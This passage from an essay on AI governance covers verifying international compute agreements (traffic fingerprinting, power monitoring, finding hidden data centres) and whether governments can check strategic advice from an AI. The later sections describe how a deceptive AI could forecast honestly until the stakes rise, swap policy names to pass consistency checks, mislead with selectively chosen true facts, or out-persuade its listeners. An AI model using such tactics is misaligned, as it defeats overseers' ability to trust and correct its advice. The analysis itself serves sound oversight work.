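A demonstration is also evidence only about the model tested. The developer can fix the behaviour and say that the next model is different, and experts disagree on the kind of judgement needed to decide whether the problem will return. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano himself agrees that there probably won't be a strong consensus about catastrophic risk until AI systems already pose a serious risk each year. He sees a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even if there were a consensus, and the response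 to COVID made him more pessimistic.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful that clear experimental results could bring rival countries together. Their historical examples, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, were frightening events rather than experiments. The ozone layer is a closer precedent, because repeatable science led countries to agree in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons. But the agreement came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and only after visible damage, the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985.

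Demonstrations are more useful than Yudkowsky's sponge because they can influence the company that is six months behind. That company can repeat a demonstration on its own model, and it presumably doesn't want to lose control either. But it might also see how well the model hacks and hurry to build a better one.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

Companies may all believe the evidence and still not slow down, because each fears that the others won't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

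In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed a statement on this problem, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that society may need the option to gain time, that the world lacks the tools to do so deliberately, and that the US government should support an international effort to develop them. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a chosen level of capability, either in one country or internationally.

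The US government has shown little enthusiasm for this. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, describes President Trump as strongly opposed to pacing and to any binding regulation of AI. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks there may be enough votes for smaller measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, making companies report incidents and stopping chip smuggling. An international agreement would also need these three measures.

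Companies could also try to agree among themselves, but Holland & Knight warns that competitors who agree to slow down may violate US antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed starting with independent evaluators who work inside each company and have nearly the same access as employees. This requires the company's consent but no new technology.

### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

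Suppose that two countries agree not to train AI above a certain size. Each worries that the other will cheat, but neither will let the other read its code. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work like this:

1. The device reads all the traffic and computes a *hash* of each batch. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data.
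2. The device sends only the hashes to the other country's inspectors. The data centre's operator keeps the original data and can watch the line to make sure nothing else gets out.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator must send the original data behind them to a secure facility that both countries trust.
4. Computers there check that the data match the hashes, then repeat the declared work to see if it gives the same results. The inspectors learn only whether the records passed.

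The operator can't invent an innocent record afterwards, because it wouldn't match a hash that the inspectors already have. If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in 1,000, however much traffic there is. If only one record in a million is false, the chance is about 0.3%. Random checks therefore suit rules against large violations much better than rules against small ones.

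Neither country has to trust a processor that the other built. Optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment does. The device also overwrites parts of each message that could hide information, using random numbers that neither side controls. To produce these, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two.

This would make it difficult for an operator to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it wouldn't stop the work itself. The most serious remaining way to get results out is to hide data in the slight variations that occur in an AI's ordinary answers for technical reasons. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, an operator could get a large model out of a very big data centre this way in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, and they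 cite recent progress on it. Somebody would also have to watch for data leaving the building by any route other than the monitored cables.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but haven't built it. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link carries 100 billion. They point to existing equipment that handles such speeds, and estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. They want security specialists to attack the design, and they leave repeating the declared work to other researchers.

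People designed this device, but an AI could help improve it, and engineers could prove some of its software correct. Rival governments would check the design unusually well, since each would look hard for any flaw that favoured the other. Neither would have the same reason to look for a flaw that favoured the AI, and both might miss one if they used copies of that AI to check the design.

### Hidden computers

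Measuring a data centre's electricity use would be simpler, but inspectors would learn little from it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia A100 chips, assuming an operator who tries to deceive the inspectors. In the worst case, power readings alone couldn't rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work, and under the tightest restrictions the researchers considered, the figure fell to 5.9%, equivalent to the work of 5,900 chips in a data centre with 100,000.

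These methods apply only to computers that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container with nothing on the outside to identify them. If a country hides its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

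How much this matters depends on the limit that the agreement sets. Four proposals they compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would then do 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and take

- 3 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup>;
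- a month to reach 10<sup>25</sup>;
- 8 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>.

A site of that size would hardly threaten an agreement with the highest limit, but it would make the lowest limit almost meaningless. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a dangerous AI, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit towards levels they can't enforce.

Countries could restrict research on such algorithms too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a country that does forbidden experiments on a small secret cluster and applies the results on its large, monitored one. Inspectors could review the code of the large training run for new methods. But this review would require expert judgement about whether the code contains an important new idea, unlike comparing two hashes, which anyone can do.

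### How soon the tools could be ready

The most detailed published estimates come from Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. These are four of the methods they rated:

| Method | What it would confirm | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count the chips | The declared chips are where they should be | High | Under 1 year |
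| Slow data links between small groups of chips | The groups can't efficiently train one large model together | High | Under 1 year |
| Repeating samples of the declared work | The chips did what the operator declared | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring processors beside the AI chips | The chips are following the rules | Medium | 2–5 years |

Slow links between chips hinder large training runs but still let the chips answer users' questions. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions takes far fewer chips and the answers are short. Scher and Thiergart warn that new training methods may need less communication, which would make limiting link speed useless.

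These estimates were rough and are now two years old, but later ones aren't much more optimistic. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could get around most of the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. In April 2026, Harack still thought a robust system would take a few years.

Besides technical monitoring, Baker and colleagues suggest some methods that could start sooner: interviewing staff, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence agencies. These can also fail, but mostly for different reasons than a chip or a sensor would, so combining them with technical monitoring should help more than running several tests that share an assumption. Baker and colleagues also warn that a monitoring system could leak secrets or give whoever runs it too much power.

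### Political will

Scher and Thiergart note that access can often replace technology. If a government lets inspectors read all of its code, they hardly need clever devices. Sceptics can therefore reasonably object that governments that really want an agreement can monitor it with simple methods, and that better sensors won't change the minds of those that don't. Christiano describes stopping the development of powerful AI as a policy problem, and says that countries have often failed at this kind of coordination even when the stakes were clear.

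Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on what governments can verify. Koopmanschap and Barten add that good monitoring lets permitted work continue, so joining an agreement means giving up less. Cankaya and colleagues quote a 2025 interview in which US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether he would support a pause, because China might not pause too. If doubt about China is his real reason for hesitating, a reliable monitoring tool could remove it.

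Nuclear test bans offer evidence for both sides. In the early 1960s seismologists couldn't reliably tell small underground tests from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal. This fits the view that countries agree only to what they can verify.

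By 1996 monitoring was much better, and countries signed a ban on all nuclear tests. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it still isn't in force. Some senators doubted that monitoring would catch very small tests. Others thought the United States might need to test its weapons again, a concern that better monitoring could not have resolved.

Countries have also signed agreements that they couldn't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and it did little to restrain the Soviet Union, which joined while secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme.

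AI agreements would be harder to monitor than nuclear test bans in at least one way. Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, but a forbidden training run uses the same chips and electricity as permitted work. Inspectors would have to get much closer to information that governments want to keep secret.

Monitoring can't show that an agreement is fair. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports China's concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up. A perfect monitoring device could prove that both countries were obeying a limit, but China might still refuse a limit that kept it behind the United States.

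The United States might not need China's agreement to begin slowing AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. It concludes that the United States could probably slow down somewhat without losing its lead. International monitoring tools would then be less urgent, because a government can inspect its own companies without a treaty. But a lead of a few months is too short to sustain a slowdown for years.

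Timing is a stronger argument for building the tools early. Political will can appear within weeks of a crisis, while Scher and Thiergart expect some of the most useful tools to take up to five years to build. If AI could reduce that to six months, governments might get a workable agreement while they still wanted one. But governments would also need time to attack each other's designs to find flaws, and they probably couldn't speed that up as much without relying on the AI they were trying to control.

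## Strategic advice

A frightening incident could create the political will for an agreement before the monitoring tools are ready. A government could accept a weak agreement now or hold out for a stronger one. The right choice might change the outcome for everyone, and it wouldn't require any new technology. If an AI understood politics and AI research better than any minister, people could ask it which to choose.

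Alice suggests something like this in the dialogue about the sealed-off prover. Before she settles on formal proofs, she wants to ask the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. The answer would be a single bit. Alice hopes that the AI can't coordinate with future AIs. Bob is sure it can, so he thinks any answer might steer the world towards a hostile future AI.

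That one-bit answer is harder to check than the enormous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which, according to *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut to 76,000 lines. A proof includes the evidence for its conclusion, which a single bit can't do. People can check a one-bit answer if they can work it out themselves, such as whether a number is prime. But they need the AI to compare the two policies because they have no reliable way to do it themselves, so they can't check its answer that way.

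Alice's restriction limits the damage. People wrote both policies, so the AI can't hide a trap in either, and the most harm it can do is pick the worse one. Suppose an honest AI picks the better policy 90% of the time and a hostile one never does. Let *h* be the probability that the AI is honest, which people can't infer from its answer. If they follow its advice, they get the better policy with probability 0.9*h*. This beats tossing a coin only if *h* is above 56%. If people would choose correctly 70% of the time on their own, the advice helps only if *h* is above 78%.

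### After the decision

Waiting for results would be a poor check on the advice even if the government had time. Suppose it accepts the weak agreement and ten years pass without a catastrophe. Judging the advice would also require knowing what would have happened if the government had held out. Nobody can rerun the 1960s, for example, to find out whether a few more years of negotiation would have produced a test ban that covered underground tests.

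The outcome that people do see may also tell them very little. Suppose that one option carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the other 5%, and that people start out thinking the government is equally likely to have chosen either. If no catastrophe follows, the probability that it chose the riskier option becomes

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) = 48.6%

which is hardly different from 50%. If a catastrophe does follow, there may be nobody left to learn from it.

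People would also have to agree on what counts as good advice. An agreement between countries might cut the risk from 10% to 8% but leave one country permanently ahead of all the others. Reasonable people would disagree about whether that is an improvement, so judging the advice is a fuzzy task even for someone who knows all the consequences.

### How long a track record needs to be

An AI's record of earlier advice is the only one of these checks that could exist before the government decides. If the AI has been right often enough about other things, people might reasonably trust its advice on this decision.

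Suppose that good forecasters are right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and you want to know whether an AI is right on 90%. You might want a test that an 80% forecaster has only a 5% chance of passing by luck, and that a 90% forecaster has an 80% chance of passing. The number of independent questions you need is roughly

((1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8))<sup>2</sup> ≈ 83

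where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. To pass, the AI has to get at least 73 of the 83 questions right. An 80% forecaster gets about 66 right on average, and a 90% forecaster about 75. A government that made two decisions of this importance every year would need more than forty years to collect 83 results.

Questions about the same subject aren't independent either. A forecaster who misjudges a war will probably get many questions about it wrong together. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions provide about as much evidence as

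*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 83 questions are worth about 9, and even a million would be worth no more than 10.

Records are particularly sparse on existential risk. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 people to forecast long-term dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in these fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 near-term questions resolved by mid-2025. The groups may be equally good, but 38 questions are too few to be sure. With that many, a test like the one above would identify a 90% forecaster less than half the time.

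### AI forecasters against the best humans

AI systems now have good forecasting track records on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One of them, from Cassi AI, was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction markets and similar platforms.

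Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this claim. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but some of its objections are fair. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. An AI can also do well by copying market prices. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market price for a question, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A government facing an unprecedented decision would have no market price for its AI to copy.

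Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having a team of ten professional forecasters compete against a team of the ten best AI systems on new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team finished 20 points per question behind. In the spring of 2026 it was 1.25 points behind, but Metaculus's 95% confidence interval ran from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead, so 99 questions weren't enough to show which team was better. In the summer the gap was 0.26 points, which was too small to be statistically significant, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

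Individual rankings are less clear. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September, and that other AIs came second and fifth. But humans took the top four places when Wilson ranked professionals and AI systems individually in the summer tournament. Luck matters more in rankings with many entrants. If all 274 AI systems in that tournament had been 80% forecasters, about 14 would have passed the earlier test by chance.

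Together, these results suggest that the best AI systems are about as good as the best humans at questions that resolve within a few months. Developers can build longer records by asking an AI about past events while hiding the outcomes from it, but *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that information about the outcomes often leaks in. It treats none of the claims of parity based on such tests as conclusive.

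### From forecasts to advice

Tournament questions are easier to score than strategic advice, and they may also reward different habits. Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for predicting how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter, but a decision is most likely to be pivotal when the world is changing fast. Even on ForecastBench, most questions resolved by early 2026 had very short time horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

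The government would be asking about AI progress, the subject on which the usual forecasting methods have the worst record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September. Some experts think that this is one large correlated error, which may not recur. Others suspect that past frequencies are a bad guide to AI.

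Advice also requires *conditional* forecasts, which predict what will happen if people choose a particular option. The institute tested these about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Even a perfect conditional forecast can be misleading about which option to choose, as a simple example shows. Suppose that an agreement always halves the risk of catastrophe, from 2% to 1% in calm times and from 20% to 10% in dangerous times. Calm and dangerous times are equally common, but governments sign agreements in 20% of calm times and 80% of dangerous ones. The risk is then

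- with an agreement, 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%;
- without one, 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%.

Even if a forecaster got both numbers exactly right, a government that compared them would conclude that agreements are dangerous. The government needs a *causal* forecast, which compares the options while holding everything else fixed. Here it could get one by asking about calm and dangerous times separately. In reality many more circumstances matter, and just ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations. An AI can work through that many, but people would have to trust that it had included the right circumstances.

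To test causal forecasts, the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game much like Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game as often as they like, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened. This tests whether an AI can tell causes from coincidences, but it doesn't establish that the AI understands real governments as well as it understands the game.

Even an excellent forecasting record wouldn't rule out deception, because an AI with its own goals could forecast honestly until something important was at stake.

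### Consistent answers

People can test some forecasts without waiting for the outcome, because probabilities must be consistent with each other. Suppose an AI gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. If it will buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 when a given candidate wins, you can sell it one ticket for each candidate and collect $1.20. At most one ticket will pay out, so you make at least 20 cents whoever wins.

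Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into ten automatic checks. One of them compares three forecasts:

P(*A*) × P(*B* if *A*) = P(*A* and *B*)

For example, if an AI gives a 40% chance that two countries will sign an agreement and a 50% chance that both will obey it if they sign, it should give a 20% chance that they will sign and obey. If it says 35%, at least one of its answers is wrong. On one set of questions, the severity of forecasters' failures on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with their inaccuracy. Other checks were much less informative. The models date from 2024, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

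Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more accurate.

The checks can't detect a lie that the AI applies consistently. An AI could work out honest probabilities for everything that might follow from the two policies, then swap the policies' names in all its answers. Every equation would still hold, because the equations don't depend on which policy is which, but the AI would recommend the worse policy. The checks do make lying harder. An AI that lied carelessly, or only about the final recommendation, could easily give itself away, and people might notice even a consistent lie if some answers contradicted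 what they already knew about one of the policies.

### Why the listener's agreement isn't a check

If people ask the AI for its reasons as well as its answer, they can decide whether they are convinced. That would be a useful check if good advice were much more convincing than bad advice.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans persuade people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each listener rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a non-political topic.

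| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved listeners | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This didn't significantly improve their results, and the AI still did better by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the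 charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 factual claims in a typical conversation. When limited to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims was a better predictor of each group's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

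Feeling convinced by an argument is poor evidence that it is sound. If a minister would accept 60% of good recommendations and 55% of bad ones, and the two are equally common, her accepting one raises the probability that it is good only from 50% to 52%.

The danger to a government may be smaller than these experiments suggest. The listeners were paid strangers on the internet who spent about 14 minutes on a question and had little reason to check anything. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, although the humans' effect was by then too small to detect. A minister could read the AI's case slowly and have her staff look up every claim. At ten minutes each, 37 claims would take about six hours, and a government could spare the time even in a crisis. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test listeners who checked the claims this way, and policy questions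 have no known correct answers that would show whether checking led them to the right conclusion.

### How much the checkable parts are worth

The best argument for using unverifiable AI advice is that people constantly act on advice they can't fully check, as patients do when they agree to an operation. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government and has customers who use its AI when making trading decisions.

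Traders and surgeons can build track records, because traders find out quickly whether they have won their bets and surgeons usually do the same operation many times. No human adviser has such a record on agreements about powerful AI, so it would be unfair to reject an AI's advice only because it lacks one. But a human adviser normally wants to survive, and people understand each other's motives fairly well. With an AI, people would have to establish that it shares their interest in survival and that they understand its motives.

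Advice also usually comes with parts that people can check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI gives a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. Its reasons include the fact that more than 200 viruses cause colds and a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light that found no significant reduction in infections. People can look these up today, even though they can't check the 7% itself for years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that AI can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis. If so, intuition would matter less, and people could check more of the reasoning.

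Sometimes a single fact is more valuable than a recommendation. In October 1962, some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba and then invade. They didn't know that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons, which American officials learned only thirty years later. An adviser who had told them this, with evidence they could confirm, would have given them a very strong reason not to invade, even if they didn't trust the adviser's judgement. An option nobody had thought of can be just as valuable, although people would still have to predict its consequences.

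An AI can mislead people with true statements by choosing which ones to report. Suppose there are 40 good reasons for one policy and 60 for another, and the AI reports 30 of the reasons for the first and none for the second. Every reason it reports would pass a fact-check. A debate between two AIs could bring out the missing reasons.

Small judgements can affect a forecast more than any of the facts. The AI explained its forecast about colds as a chain of steps that must all succeed. In a chain of five steps, raising the chance of each from 60% to 70% raises the chance that all of them succeed from 7.8% to 16.8%. The arithmetic is correct either way, but few people could say with confidence whether 60% or 70% is right for a step nobody has ever tried.

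A government can test how much of an AI's advice it is taking on trust. It could give a group of officials the facts, calculations and options that its staff have confirmed, without the AI's recommendation or probabilities, and ask them to choose. If they clearly prefer the same policy, the checkable parts may be enough. If they are split, the government would be relying on the AI's judgement to decide.
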